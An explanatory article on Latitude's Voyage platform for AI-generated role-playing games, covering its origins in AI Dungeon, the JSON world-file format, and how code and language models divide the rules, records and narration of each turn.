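# Voyage, Latitude's platform for AI-generated role-playing games

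## What Latitude announced, and the games it grew out of

Voyage is an online platform for text-based role-playing games in which an AI writes the story as the player plays. Latitude, the company behind the text adventure AI Dungeon, launched Voyage on 21 April 2026 in an expanded beta, a limited-access test version. In August 2026 it opened the beta to everyone on the web, iOS and Android. Players type what their character does in ordinary sentences, then read what happens. They can also create the worlds they play in.

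In a role-playing game, or RPG, the player acts as a character whose abilities, possessions and choices shape a story. RPGs began as tabletop games. In Dungeons & Dragons, the best-known example, a few friends each play one character, while another person, the game master, describes the world, applies the rules and speaks for the non-player characters (NPCs), such as innkeepers, rivals and monsters. Computer RPGs kept the characters and the rules but had no game master, so writers compose the NPCs' lines in advance and players can do only what the developers thought of. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder and chief executive, wanted AI Dungeon to lift that limit. In Digital Trends' *Voyage is an A.I. gaming paradise where bots write the rules*, he gave the example of AI Dungeon players who meet a troll and, instead of fighting it, offer it a cupcake, discover a shared love of pastry and open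 a shop in the city. He said stories like that could never happen in another game.

In Voyage, language models do much of the game master's work, while ordinary software handles the rules and records. A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what follows the text it receives. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, so it can continue almost any story a player begins. The model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called the context window, and text outside the window does not affect what it writes.

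### AI Dungeon

Walton first tried a language model at a hackathon, in March 2019 by his recollection. The model was GPT-2, and OpenAI had released only a small version of it by then. It "could barely write a coherent sentence", Walton told James Currier, whose firm has invested in Latitude, in *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*, an episode of The NFX Podcast recorded in early 2026. But he had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his family, and he saw the model as a way to bring the freedom of those sessions to a computer game.

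He was a student working in a university AI lab, and he spent months training GPT-2 further on adventure stories until it could continue its part of a story. Digital Trends reported that early versions would describe knights going into battle with a dragon and then switch to a review of a fantasy game. The error makes sense for a model that predicts text, because many sentences about knights and dragons on the web are in game reviews.

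Running the model required graphics processors (GPUs), which Walton could not afford to rent for the public. So he released AI Dungeon as a Google Colab notebook, a free page of code that each player opened and ran on Google's machines. He told Currier that his idea was to "let Google pay for the GPU". By his account, about 100,000 people played within a day.

A company couldn't sustain that arrangement. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Latitude put the game online in December 2019. An ordinary computer game costs its maker little extra when somebody plays for another hour, but every turn in AI Dungeon sends a new request to a model, which costs money, so the computing bill grew with the number of players. Latitude raised money from investors and began to charge a subscription.

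In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, a much stronger model that ran on OpenAI's own servers. Latitude switched some players over without telling them, to compare the two groups, and the players noticed at once. Walton still uses this story to argue for building games on AI. His team had done little more than "change a string", the piece of text in the code that names the model, and the whole game improved. He contrasts this with Skyrim, a large fantasy RPG that can't be improved that way. By late 2021 AI Dungeon ran on GPT-2 for free players and GPT-3 for subscribers. Walton believes it was for a long time the largest single user of OpenAI's models, partly because their tendency to invent things, which made them bad at answering questions, made for funny adventures. The freedom the game gave players also led to a long dispute over what they could write and who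 could read it.

### Why a story from one model drifts

Even with better prose, AI Dungeon was not an RPG. The Verge's *AI Dungeon's creator Latitude launches new Voyage game platform* (2021) described it as weird and a lot of fun but light on game mechanics, closer to interactive fiction. This is because of how such a game works at its simplest. The player types an action, and the software adds it to the end of the story so far and sends the model as much of the text as fits. The model writes a likely continuation, the software adds that too, and the player types again. Only the story itself records what has happened. The software keeps no list of what the character carries, no map and no count of wounds.

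Even the story soon exceeded what the early models could take in. GPT-2's limit was 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 750 words of English, and GPT-3's was twice that. If a player hides a key under a floorboard and comes back for it twenty turns later, the scene with the key may no longer be in the text the model receives. The model then writes whatever is plausible to find under a floorboard, which may well be something other than the key, such as dust.

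Newer models can read far more text, so the key stays in view for longer, but the game still has no separate record of its current state. Say a character starts with twelve coins, pays five for a boat, finds three and loses some to a pickpocket. The present total appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to work it out from the whole story each time it matters, and a wrong total reads as smoothly as the right one. The model can make similar mistakes about people and places. A smith who died in the spring can sell horseshoes in the autumn, and an inn can lose its back door. Walton gave Digital Trends a related example from a conventional game. A talking AI character added to Skyrim may promise the player a sword for killing a dragon when the game contains neither the dragon nor the sword.

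Text generators also tend to continue a story as if whatever the player claims is true. If a player types "I take the crown out of my bag", the likely continuation is one in which the crown exists, because in most stories a sentence like that is true and nothing checks what the bag contains. The Verge wrote in 2021 that text generators have no built-in sense of whether an action succeeds or fails, and that a system added to judge this may not agree with human intuition. Latitude now calls the behaviour of most AI systems "agreeable improvisation" in its release for the 2026 launch, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*. This is worse for an RPG than an occasional absurdity, because players have no reason to steal a crown they can just claim to have, and strength, money and danger stop mattering.

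In 2021 Walton told The Verge that a serious AI game that needed a high level of coherence would have a hard time until the technology improved, and that it was better to let the game be "crazier and wacky". By early 2026 he had nearly reversed his position. On The NFX Podcast he cited Genie, a Google system that generates explorable scenes from a description, as an example of an unconstrained model. He said its memory fades after about sixty seconds and it has no rules by which a player could get stronger. His remedy is a second layer of software, the World Engine, which keeps the facts of the game outside the model.

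### The first Voyage, and Heroes

Latitude had already used the name Voyage for an earlier platform for AI games. It announced a closed beta of that platform in December 2021 and opened a waiting list to AI Dungeon's users. Digital Trends covered it in January 2022, which is why people sometimes date it to that year. The first Voyage was a collection of small experiments that included AI Dungeon. In Medieval Problems, the player ruled a kingdom by typing orders to advisers, and the game rated how well each order worked out. In Things, players combined objects with no fixed recipes, so a camera and the internet might make YouTube. In Pixel This, players guessed at a picture that an AI drew and slowly sharpened.

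Medieval Problems was an attempt to make an AI game in which the player's actions could fail. It had a success rating, but The Verge's reporter played it and found the scoring "pretty forgiving and more than a bit random", so the player's decisions did not yet matter much.

Latitude also planned to let subscribers type out a personality or backstory for an AI character, and chain ready-made modules together to control what happened behind the scenes, without writing code. So the idea of making a game by describing it is at least four years older than the current product. Walton told Digital Trends that the company had always seen AI Dungeon as "5% of what we want to build".

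By October 2023 Latitude was focusing on a different project, AI Dungeon Heroes. *Heroes Early Preview*, a help page for players, introduced it as the next major update to AI Dungeon and "a full-fledged RPG with inventory, quests, character levels, skills". Latitude admitted there that many users had expected AI Dungeon to be exactly that when they first played it. The company picked testers from the active members of its Discord community and named them Trial Pioneers. After about three months it would promote them to full Pioneers or rotate them out.

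Latitude did not mention Voyage on that page, but Heroes looks like its direct ancestor. The listed features are close to what Voyage now offers, and for Voyage, Latitude again hand-picked the first testers from the community and called them Pioneers. The party games of 2021 have much less in common with Voyage.

### The 2026 launch

Latitude opened the new Voyage in stages. According to its *How do I get Voyage Access?*, the company first admitted the Pioneers, then admitted players from a waiting list in waves. In the expanded beta that followed, people who already had access could give invite codes to friends, and active players received more codes every few weeks. Anyone without a code could still join someone else's multiplayer game as a guest. When Latitude announced in April that it had "launched" Voyage, newcomers still needed an invitation or admission from the waiting list to start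 their own game. This remained true in June and ended with the open beta in August. Accounts of the game from the spring therefore describe an earlier version and come from people who had made some effort to get in.

How long Latitude spent on Voyage depends on what one counts. In its April 2026 release, the company cited "five years of R&D and six prototype engines", which would put the start in spring 2021, some months before the first Voyage appeared. But on The NFX Podcast, a few weeks or months before the launch, Currier suggested to Walton that Voyage had been in development for about a year and a half, and Walton answered "Yeah". That would put the start in the second half of 2024, after Heroes had gone to testers.

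The two figures can both be right. The longer one probably covers everything Latitude tried after AI Dungeon, including abandoned work, and the shorter one the product that players now see. Walton also said in the same interview that the company had been building the World Engine for "the last few years," which falls somewhere in between. The release doesn't list the six engines or describe what was wrong with the first five, so an outsider can infer little from the number about how mature the sixth is. The year and a half is the safer estimate of the game's age.

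Latitude also presented Voyage as the first RPG in which "nothing is scripted". Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with Latitude's earlier game, AI Dungeon, which had no script either. If Voyage is new, it is because it has rules and records that can hold players to the consequences of their choices, which AI Dungeon lacked.

### The four claims

Four promises in the release can be held against evidence, and the wording matters for each.

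Latitude wrote that "world creation is as easy as describing it in natural language". Its examples are an 18th-century fishing village under alien attack and a noir mystery on a space station. Walton was a little more cautious on the podcast, saying that building a world with AI takes "minutes to hours", which suggests that the work can involve more than typing a description.

Latitude says that characters show depth by "remembering past interactions and details with clarity and across sessions", and that they "take action based on their own internal motivations", which includes holding grudges and changing sides. A character could easily do one without the other. For example, an NPC might remember every insult but never act on any of them.

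Walton's favourite example is a Saturday he spent playing an early version from about eight in the morning until nine at night. He was a fugitive from a tyrant called the void queen, and almost nobody would help him. A robot guard tried to kill him in an abandoned workshop, but he overrode its defences and it became his only friend. An ambush later destroyed it. He tried to rebuild its core and failed, and was close to tears when his roommate came in. The repair would have worked in a game that agrees to whatever the player types, so the story hints that Voyage resists the player more than AI Dungeon does. But Walton is selling the game and told the story about a year later, and it doesn't show whether a rule prevented the repair or the model simply wrote a sad scene well.

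Latitude promised that "storylines emerge from player decisions", with no dialogue trees and no "pre-planned destinies". GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* otherwise follows the release closely, but it describes a game without "pre-planned quests", which is a more specific claim. A storyline is whatever the player can look back on afterwards, but a quest in an RPG normally has a goal, some way of telling that the player has reached it, and often a reward. Software has to represent those somehow, even if no human wrote them in advance.

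Finally, Latitude promises that "the game keeps evolving even after you log off". This is not among the release's three headline features and appears without explanation in the standard product paragraph at the end. On the podcast, Walton made a more modest claim, that a player can leave a location, come back a thousand turns later and find it still there. That only requires the software to store the location unchanged. For the world to evolve in the player's absence, the software would have to change it, either while the player is away or all at once when they return. Latitude did not specify in the release which it meant.

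## How a written description becomes a playable world

Latitude promises that anyone can use its World Generator to create a world by describing it. The author writes a few paragraphs about the setting, and the tool turns them into a playable world within minutes, according to Latitude's guide for world authors. The tool produces a world file, which sets out the game's places, characters and rules, along with instructions to the AI. The file is in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of information. Latitude compares it to the outline of a school essay. The author can play the new world at once or edit the file first, and can then publish the world for others.

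The fullest description of the file is VoyageWiki's *V33 reference*, an unofficial community guide. It covers version 33 of the format as of June 2026, two months before the open beta, so Latitude may have changed some details since. Its contributors tested some of the behaviour they describe and inferred some of the rest. The sample instructions are their own advice to authors, not the prompts that Latitude uses.

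### A fishing village as a world file

In April 2026, TechCrunch's *AI Dungeon maker Latitude unveils Voyage, a platform for creating AI-powered RPGs* gave the example of a fishing village haunted by a sea monster. The details below are invented to show how such a village fits the format and are not output from the World Generator.

Suppose the author writes that Hollin Bay is a poor village on a cold coast, that something in the water has taken three boats since spring, that magic is rare, and that the player arrives on the supply boat looking for work. Most of this belongs in the world background, a text of up to 5,000 characters that the models receive each time they generate a story turn, character or quest.

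Smaller details, such as the villagers' refusal to whistle aboard a boat, go into separate lore entries of up to 4,000 characters each. The engine searches these by meaning and gives the model only the ones that seem relevant to the scene. This lets a world hold up to 500,000 characters of lore, far more than would be sensible to send to the model every turn. But the entries compete with one another in the search, so VoyageWiki recommends 50 to 100 narrow entries over 300 broad ones.

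A story start sets the opening scene, including where the player begins and what is happening there. A world can have up to 100 of them, so one player might step off the supply boat while another wakes in the house of a drowned fisherman. According to the wiki, if the author describes the boat's arrival in the past tense, the model may open the game after the player has landed.

The map has four levels. A realm is a whole world or country, and most games need only one. Regions fill the squares of a grid inside the realm, and locations sit at points within a region. Larger locations contain areas, such as a harbour and a net loft, and each area lists the others a character can walk to from there.

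Factions are groups with shared aims. In Hollin Bay they could be the boat owners, who want the crews back at sea, and the crews, who want the owners to pay for a hunt. Factions and locations can have hidden information that guides the models but that the player can't read.

Other parts of the file describe what characters can do. The author names the attributes, such as strength or endurance, and ties each skill to one of them. Players choose traits when they create a character. A "Deckhand" trait could add 10 to the seamanship skill and put an oilskin coat in the player's bag. The coat needs its own item entry because the file must define all starting equipment.

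Abilities are named techniques that add a bonus to an attempt, and some need several turns before the character can use them again. The engine can calculate the bonus, but if the author also writes that an ability calms everyone aboard in a storm, the narrating model has to apply that effect from the description because no field in the file represents it. The file also has sections for characters, written quests and triggers, which are rules that change the game when a condition is met.

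This extract defines the realm, one region and two locations:

```json
{
  "realms": {
    "The Cold Sea": {
      "name": "The Cold Sea",
      "basicInfo": "A few poor islands that trade with the mainland twice a year."
    }
  },
  "regions": {
    "Saltmere Coast": {
      "name": "Saltmere Coast",
      "basicInfo": "Low cliffs and shingle beaches. Fog covers the coast on most mornings. Nearly everyone lives by fishing.",
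      "x": 0,
      "y": 0,
      "realm": "The Cold Sea"
    }
  },
  "locations": {
    "Hollin Bay": {
      "name": "Hollin Bay",
      "basicInfo": "A village of forty houses around a stone harbour. It has lost three boats since spring.",
      "hiddenInfo": "The monster follows the sound of the harbour bell. Ruth Pell, the harbour master, knows this and rings it at night to draw the monster away from the boats.",
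      "x": 10,
      "y": -5,
      "radius": 3,
      "region": "Saltmere Coast",
      "complexityType": "complex",
      "detailType": "detailed",
      "areas": {
        "Harbour": {
          "description": "A stone quay with eleven boats and room for fourteen. The bell hangs at the far end.",
          "paths": ["Net Loft"]
        },
        "Net Loft": {
          "description": "A long attic that smells of tar, where the crews mend nets and argue.",
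          "paths": ["Harbour"]
        }
      }
    },
    "Skerry Light": {
      "name": "Skerry Light",
      "basicInfo": "A lighthouse on a rock out at sea. The lamp still burns, but nobody has seen the keeper for a month.",
      "x": 28,
      "y": -20,
      "radius": 2,
      "region": "Saltmere Coast",
      "complexityType": "complex",
      "detailType": "basic"
    }
  }
}
```

These entries contain every field that the wiki's schema (its formal list of fields and permitted values) requires for a realm, a region and a location. A complete file also needs other sections, such as skills and story starts. Names must match exactly, so the village's region must be "Saltmere Coast", not "the coast". The two areas list each other so that a player can walk both ways. Since x increases to the east and y to the south, the lighthouse lies north-east of the village.

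Voyage's editor checks for missing fields and values of the wrong type, but it accepts unknown fields. It would therefore accept a misspelling of the label "hiddenInfo", and the models would probably never receive the secret about the bell.

### The author's instructions to the models

The world file also contains instructions for how the models should write. Voyage splits the models' work into tasks, each a separate kind of request, such as narrating a turn or filling in a new location. VoyageWiki's *World Config JSON* lists fifteen tasks that authors can influence. A single instruction can be up to 5,000 characters long, or roughly 800 words, and all the author's instructions for one task can total up to 20,000 characters.

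The engine combines its own text with the author's in a fixed order:

1. It loads the base instructions for the task.
2. It loads the author's instructions from the world file.
3. Some tasks have named slots with default text. Narration, for example, has one for "Style Principles". If the author has filled a slot, the engine uses the author's text there. Otherwise it keeps the default.
4. It adds any further instructions from the author after the defaults.
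5. It joins all the pieces that aren't empty into one text.

Slot names are case-sensitive, so an author who types "style principles" does not replace the default text. The engine would presumably send the model both the default and the new text.

The author can overwrite the defaults in the slots, but the base instructions apparently stay. If they conflict with the author's text, the model has to weigh one against the other. VoyageWiki suggests declaring in an opening heading, in capitals, that the author's rules take priority over anything above. The model still has to interpret this heading like any other text. VoyageWiki's contributors find that it usually works, but they give no success rate and advise authors not to rely on it for anything that must happen every time.

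### What the models add during play

The author can decide a great deal before anyone plays, but no world file covers everything a player might look for.

| | The author can set before play | Models can add during play |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Regions, locations and areas | Areas in unfinished locations, and new regions |
| Factions | Public and hidden aims | Factions for new regions |
| Characters | Named individuals | Anyone else the story needs |
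| Items | Starting equipment | Nearly everything players find later |
| Skills | Names, descriptions and rates of progress | Skills the author never listed |
| Story | Opening scenes and written quests | Narration and further quests |

The author can switch off new regions and new skills. With both off, players of Hollin Bay can't sail into a region a model has just made up or learn a skill the author never planned for. The author's entries set only the starting position, though. Characters can die during play, and a trigger can move the party or reveal a secret faction.

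The Skerry Light, a lighthouse, combines the author's text with a model's additions. Its entry has a short description but no areas, and the value "basic" marks it as unfinished. When the player first lands there, the engine picks a location archetype at random from a list in the world file. A model then uses the existing description, the archetype and the author's instructions for the task to write a set of areas, the paths between them and some hidden information. The engine runs this task only for complex locations that lack such details, so the lighthouse should stay the same on later visits.

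An archetype is a short note about mood and conflict. One of the wiki's examples, "Transit Point", describes a place where strangers share tables without giving their names and somebody always watches the exits. Because the engine picks archetypes at random, the wiki recommends themes that could suit any building or landscape. An archetype written for forests might be assigned to a lighthouse, whereas "Transit Point" could give the Skerry Light a bunk room for stranded sailors and a logbook of every boat that passed. If the author has also asked for sea damage in every place on this coast, the model should include that too.

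The engine creates new regions in much the same way. When the party first enters a region without details, the engine draws a region archetype, which covers geography, power, history and atmosphere. A model then writes the region's description, factions and locations. Numerical settings guide how much it writes. The wiki's sample file specifies eight locations and four factions per region, with locations at least five units apart in a region 100 units wide.

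Ordinary software draws the archetype at random from the author's list. If the list is empty, the game crashes the first time the engine needs an archetype. If it is short, the same themes repeat, so the wiki recommends 10 to 15 archetypes for locations and 15 to 30 for regions. An author who dislikes the system can tell the model to ignore the archetype, but the engine still draws one, and the model may sometimes follow it anyway.

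Some places in the narration never get a record. If a scene ends somewhere the map doesn't cover, such as a rowing boat halfway to the lighthouse, the engine puts the party in a generic location called "Wilderness".

### Keeping the pictures in one style

Voyage also generates portraits and pictures of places. Each picture is a separate request, so without guidance a village could look like a photograph in one image and a cartoon in the next. The author can write separate image instructions for characters, locations and regions, each up to 5,000 characters long, and the engine adds the relevant one to every image request. For Hollin Bay, all three might begin with "muted watercolour, grey-green palette, low morning light".

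One instruction can have labelled sections for different subjects. The author might ask for a portrait from the waist up under "Humanoid" and for the whole body under "Creature", so that a monster's picture doesn't show only its face. VoyageWiki also recommends splitting each instruction into a block about style that stays the same in every request and a list of slots for details that change, such as clothing, hair or scales.

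This makes the style more consistent but doesn't guarantee it. If the author describes a character as glowing with golden light, that detail conflicts with the grey-green palette, and the result depends on the image model. Authors are also better off describing the style they want than listing styles to avoid, because some image models ignore phrases such as "no oil painting". VoyageWiki doesn't document how Voyage handles such phrases.

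### Mods

Authors can share parts of worlds as well as whole ones. VoyageWiki's *Modding* defines a mod as a partial world file that other authors can add to their own worlds. Somebody could publish a mod with a dozen shipwrecks, and Hollin Bay's author could add them all without writing anything. Latitude's guide says that players can also create new worlds by combining several mods.

The author picks the mods, puts them in order and presses Apply, and the engine adds their entries to the world's own. Two files conflict when they use the same label for different things. VoyageWiki documents the outcome for the name filter, a list that replaces names the models overuse, such as Elara. In that filter, the world's own entry overrides a mod's, and a mod higher in the list overrides a lower one. A remix, an editable personal copy of a published world, takes priority over every mod.

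The combined world still has to fit the size limits for a single world. If it doesn't, the editor shows only a message that it failed to build the mods, and the author has to remove them one by one to find the cause. Missing content is harder to notice. The wiki's contributors have directly tested how items merge, but not most other sections, and they report that many users have seen content disappear. This happens most often on remixes with mods added. The contributors' workaround is to copy the remix's file into a new world before adding any mods, which suggests that combining worlds is less reliable than Latitude's description implies.

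### Tools for writing the file

Voyage's own editor includes a map, where the author clicks on an empty square to create a region, or inside a region to create a location, and types the descriptions into a side panel. Areas, paths and factions must still be written in JSON. Community members have built Voyage Forge, a visual editor that covers the format and checks entries as the author works. VoyageWiki also lets AI agents query its reference section by section and submit world files for checking.

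*The World Puppeteer* uses such agents for nearly all of the writing. It is a customised version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that acts like a theatrical ringmaster. The author first describes the world they want, and the main agent interviews them until the details are specific. It then passes the work to specialised agents, which can run in parallel, and never edits the JSON itself. Twenty of them write content, including one each for locations, factions, abilities and lore. Each follows a reference file that defines the correct structure for its part. Scripts catch malformed entries, and a final step compiles everything into one world file.

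The scripts can detect a missing field in the entry for Hollin Bay, but they can't assess whether the mystery of the bell is fun to solve. The set-up also requires a code editor, the Claude Code extension and Node.js (a program for running scripts), so it suits people already comfortable with programming tools.

### How much of a world is AI-generated

The phrase "fully AI-generated worlds" is nearly accurate for a world straight from the World Generator. A person supplies a few paragraphs, and models write most of the rest, before and during play. But the premise still comes from the person, and the rules run on software that Latitude built. At launch, Latitude emphasized the human contribution, saying that "every world is player-created".

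Latitude's claim that creating a world is as easy as describing it is plausible for a playable world, but by the company's own advice a great one takes much more work. Its guide tells authors who want a "truly great world" to expect to spend plenty of time on the details, collect feedback from players and then revise. Tools such as World Puppeteer can do the typing, but somebody still has to answer the interview questions, play the result and notice problems, for example that every visitor to Hollin Bay learns the secret of the bell within five minutes.

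## How a turn is played: rules, records and narration

According to Latitude's April release, the World Engine keeps the facts of the game and enforces the rules, and language models write the story within those limits. The company called the engine "an impartial Game Master" that sits on top of the AI, and said it tracks health, inventory, currency, geography and relationships over thousands of turns, so the AI "can't hallucinate them away".

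According to VoyageWiki's mechanics pages, ordinary code does the arithmetic and stores the results. AI models write the prose, but they also interpret what the player is trying to do, rate how hard it is, and use the story to determine what has changed.

Voyage reportedly uses several models, including Google's Gemini Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model that runs on Google's servers, and Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. Latitude didn't name any models in the release or explain what each one does. Fast, cheap models would suit a game that may need several requests for every sentence a player types.

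### The order of events

A player in Hollin Bay, the invented fishing village, types a sentence and gets back a few paragraphs. VoyageWiki describes two model calls in between, one to classify the action and one to narrate it, but its own list of tasks implies that there are often more. This is the most likely order:

| Step | Who does it | Is the order documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the player's action into a type | Model | Yes, it comes first |
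| Run triggers that watch for player actions | Code, sometimes with a model | Yes, before the narration |
| Choose a skill and a difficulty | Model | No, but the check needs both |
| Calculate whether the action succeeds | Code | Yes, before the narration |
| Choose what NPCs try to do | Model | No |
| Calculate damage | Code | No |
| Write the story | Model | Yes |
| Run all other triggers | Code, sometimes with a model | Yes, after the narration |
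| Update the inventory and NPCs | Model | No, but probably after the narration |

The first model chooses from 17 types, including attacking, healing, travelling, sleeping and an "other" type for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. A real attack, a sparring match and an attempt to capture someone are three separate types. The classifier is designed to be cautious about movement, so a player who says "I need to get to the lighthouse" stays in the village until they set off.

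### Buying the harpoon

Suppose the player asks a fisherman called Tam what he wants for his harpoon. None of the 17 types is for buying, taking or giving. The classifier probably treats the question as an interaction with an NPC, and the code seems to have no separate procedure for sales. A conventional game would open a shop menu, check that the player has enough money and swap the coins for the harpoon in one step. In Voyage, a model narrates the conversation and other model tasks work out what changed hands.

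VoyageWiki names two of these tasks. One adds and removes inventory items, and the other writes the entry for any item new to the game, including its description and bonuses. So if the harpoon isn't in the world file, a model decides how good a weapon it is. It might give the harpoon 3 points of damage, and the code would apply exactly that number from then on.

According to the wiki, without explicit rules the engine adds goods to the player's inventory that the player has only looked at or heard described, and completes purchases before the player has agreed to them. So a player could admire Tam's harpoon and then find it in their bag, whether or not they were charged for it.

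Their remedy is for the author to add an instruction that "awareness is not possession." The instruction allows a purchase only after somebody has stated a price and the player has then paid or agreed to it in the same scene. Under this rule, the question to Tam changes nothing. If Tam asks for eight silver and the player hands it over, the model should remove the coins and add the harpoon.

The author also has to file the rule under the right label. The task that defines new items receives everything the author has written about items, but the task that changes the inventory receives only the text labelled "custom". If the author files the purchase rule under "Shopping", the inventory task doesn't receive it and can't apply it.

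The documented fields for an item don't include a price, and VoyageWiki warns that the engine generates inconsistent prices unless the author supplies a price list. Tam might charge eight silver for an item today and thirty for the same item next week. Coins merge into one pile only if their name matches the world's currency, so if a model records "silver pieces" in a world whose currency is "Silver", the player may end up with two kinds of money.

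When the records are wrong, the player can ask for a correction in a separate chat with the narrator. There, a model can use a fixed set of tools to add or remove items, change health or skills, move the party, or rewrite the last passage of the story. A player who paid Tam and received nothing can ask for the harpoon, but so can one who never paid, and VoyageWiki mentions no rule that makes the narrator refuse. This makes the Game Master less strict than Latitude's description suggests.

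### Throwing it

The player should equip the harpoon before using it. A character can use an item without equipping it, but won't get its bonuses. The engine handles equipping in code. If a gutting knife already fills the only weapon slot, the engine removes the knife and its bonuses and puts the harpoon in.

That night Ruth Pell rings the harbour bell, and the monster comes. The player types "I throw the harpoon at its eye", and the first model classifies this as an attack. A model then picks a skill and judges the difficulty. Say the author has created a combat skill called harpooning, which depends on strength. Its description can include target numbers, such as 15 to hit a seal on a rock and 25 to hit something moving in the dark. The author can also define a general scale from "Easy" to "Impossible", although the wiki's mechanics pages don't give the numbers behind such labels. Here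 the model chooses 25.

The code then calculates a total, using this formula from VoyageWiki:

```text
total = card drawn
      + skill level × skill modifier
      + (attribute − 10) × attribute modifier
      + bonus for this type of skill
      + 10 during the first 50 turns
      + modifiers for the circumstances
```

The character has a harpooning level of 20 and a strength of 14, and the game is on its twelfth turn. With the wiki's sample modifiers of 1 for skills and 2.5 for attributes, skill contributes 20, strength contributes 10 and the early turns contribute another 10. If the other bonuses are zero, the character starts from 40, and the rest of the result depends on the card.

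The card takes the place of a die roll. At medium difficulty the deck has eight cards: −40, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20, 20 and 40. The engine draws cards at random without putting them back, then refills the deck once it is empty. This limits streaks of bad luck. With dice, a player can roll the worst result five times in a row, but the −40 card can come up at most twice in a row, as the last card before a refill and the first one after.

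Suppose the player draws −10. The total is 30, which beats the target by 5. With a full deck, six of the eight cards would have been enough, a 75% chance of success. After turn 50 the early bonus disappears and only five cards are enough, so the same throw has a 62.5% chance of success. A player's impression of Voyage from the first evening is therefore based on a slightly easier game than the one that follows.

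The difficulty setting changes the deck. "Very hard" adds four negative cards, which would cut the chance of the early throw to 58%, and "very easy" adds four positive ones, which would raise it to 83%. Players can change the setting during a game.

The engine also limits how much any one part of the sum can add or subtract. The default limit is 25, so the −40 card counts as −25. Most authors raise the limit to between 80 and 100 so that high skill levels count for more.

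Abilities can also add a bonus. The wiki recommends a bonus of 30 for an ability that requires skill level 30, and says the engine multiplies the bonus by a world setting, for which it gives 10 as the balanced value. The result would be 300, three times the highest limit that most authors use. Unless one of the wiki's figures is wrong, almost any ability makes success nearly certain.

Skills improve with use, and the code tracks the experience points. At the wiki's sample settings, reaching level 21 in harpooning takes 900 points. A common combat skill like this one earns 40 points per success, so the player needs 23 successful throws. A character without the skill can learn it by trying. The chance of learning it is a base value plus a small amount for each point of the relevant attribute, or 24% for a character with a strength of 14.

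### From the result to the prose

The gap between the total and the target determines which of five results the player gets, from critical failure to critical success. The wiki's mechanics pages don't list the range for each result, so beating the target by 5 could be a full success or a partial one.

The narrating model receives the result and invents the events that lead to it. It usually doesn't state that the player has failed. A harpoon throw that narrowly fails might glance off the monster's brow, while a throw that fails badly might end with the line catching the thrower's ankle and dragging them along the quay. According to VoyageWiki, the model takes into account the size of the failure, the tone of the world and the personalities of the NPCs involved. Authors can steer it further, for example by asking that failed attempts at sneaking always make a noise.

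In Voyage, code settles the result of an action before the model starts to write. This is the biggest change from AI Dungeon, where players could usually succeed just by saying that they had. The model's narration still has to match the result, but VoyageWiki describes no later step in which code checks that it does.

### Damage and health

The monster's health depends on its level and its tier, a label that runs from "trivial" to "mythic":

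```text
NPC health = (health per level × level + minimum health) × tier multiplier
```

The wiki's sample values are 12 points per level and a minimum of 66. The "boss" tier has a multiplier of 1.7, so a level 7 boss has (12 × 7 + 66) × 1.7 = 255 points.

The damage from the harpoon is harder to calculate because VoyageWiki doesn't give the base damage of an attack or the exact order of the steps. Assume a base of 40 and a player at level 3:

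1. Strength adds half of whatever exceeds 6, rounded down. A strength of 14 adds 4, which makes 44.
2. Each point of weapon damage adds 10%. The harpoon's 3 points raise the total to 57.2.
3. The monster is four levels above the player, which reduces the damage by 17%, to about 47.5.
4. A hidden random step removes anything from 0 to 40 points.

The same successful throw could therefore do 7 points of damage or 47, and the player would need at least six hits to kill the monster. If the monster's entry lists a vulnerability to piercing damage, the engine multiplies that damage by 1.5. A resistance halves it and an immunity reduces it to zero. The names of damage types have to match exactly, so a monster resistant to "poison" gets no protection in a world that calls the damage type "poisoned".

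When the monster hits back, its tier multiplies its damage by 1.35. Each point of the player's armour reduces incoming damage by 0.1%, up to 90%. At the values the wiki recommends, leather blocks about 1% of damage and a full suit of plate blocks 6–10%. The higher-level side also takes less damage, with the reduction reaching 27.5% at a gap of ten levels, so gaining a few levels on an enemy can protect a character better than buying armour.

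The player's own maximum health follows another formula:

```text
player health = starting maximum
              + gain per level × (level − 1)
              + 5 for every five levels
```

With a starting maximum of 80 and a gain of 10 per level, the level 3 player has 100 points.

The wiki is less clear about how an NPC's health gets updated. It presents the damage rules above as engine arithmetic, and the narrator's chat tools can retrieve a combat log with damage calculations, which suggests that code does the main calculation. But the wiki also describes a task in which a model updates NPCs, with sample instructions to apply damage whenever the recent story shows a hit. If the code has already subtracted 30 points for the harpoon, the model could subtract them again.

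The engine's rules and the sample instructions also conflict about death. Under the engine's rules, ordinary NPCs die as soon as their health reaches zero, while bosses and the player's companions have three turns in which someone may still save them. Under the sample instructions, an NPC at zero health is only unconscious or badly wounded until the story confirms the death. An author who copies these instructions may be telling the model to contradict the engine. For the player's character, the author writes what should happen at zero health, such as capture or rescue, and the narrator applies it.

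### Other resources

Health is one of up to nine resources that a world can track. In Hollin Bay the author might add warmth, with a maximum of 60 and a recharge rate of −2. The code then changes it every turn:

```text
next value = current value + recharge rate
```

After ten turns on the water, a character who started with 60 has 40 left. A separate setting controls how much of the resource a rest restores, from none to all.

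The code has no field for a condition, such as recovering warmth only beside a fire, so the author has to write it as an instruction for a model to follow. Models also judge many of the gains and losses in the story. The author describes what should reduce health and roughly by how much, for example 5 to 15 points for a minor wound. VoyageWiki advises also listing things that should leave health unchanged, because a model may otherwise deduct health when the narration mentions that an old wound aches.

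### Is the World Engine deterministic?

Voyage draws cards at random, and its hidden damage step is random too. It is therefore not deterministic in the usual computing sense, in which the same input and starting state always produce the same result, although Latitude calls the World Engine "a deterministic system that governs world state, character memory, and rule enforcement".

But randomness is normal in an RPG, and Latitude probably means, in a looser sense, that fixed rules rather than the AI determine what happens. In that sense, the claim is true of some parts of the game.

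| Code can guarantee | A model has to judge |
|---|---|
| The total of a skill check | Which skill applies and how hard the task is |
| The bonus from an equipped harpoon | Whether the player has bought the harpoon |
| Two points of warmth lost each turn | Whether an aching wound costs health |
| The wait before an ability can be used again | What the ability does beyond its bonus |
| A trigger based on place, turn number or a stored value | A trigger based on the meaning of the story |

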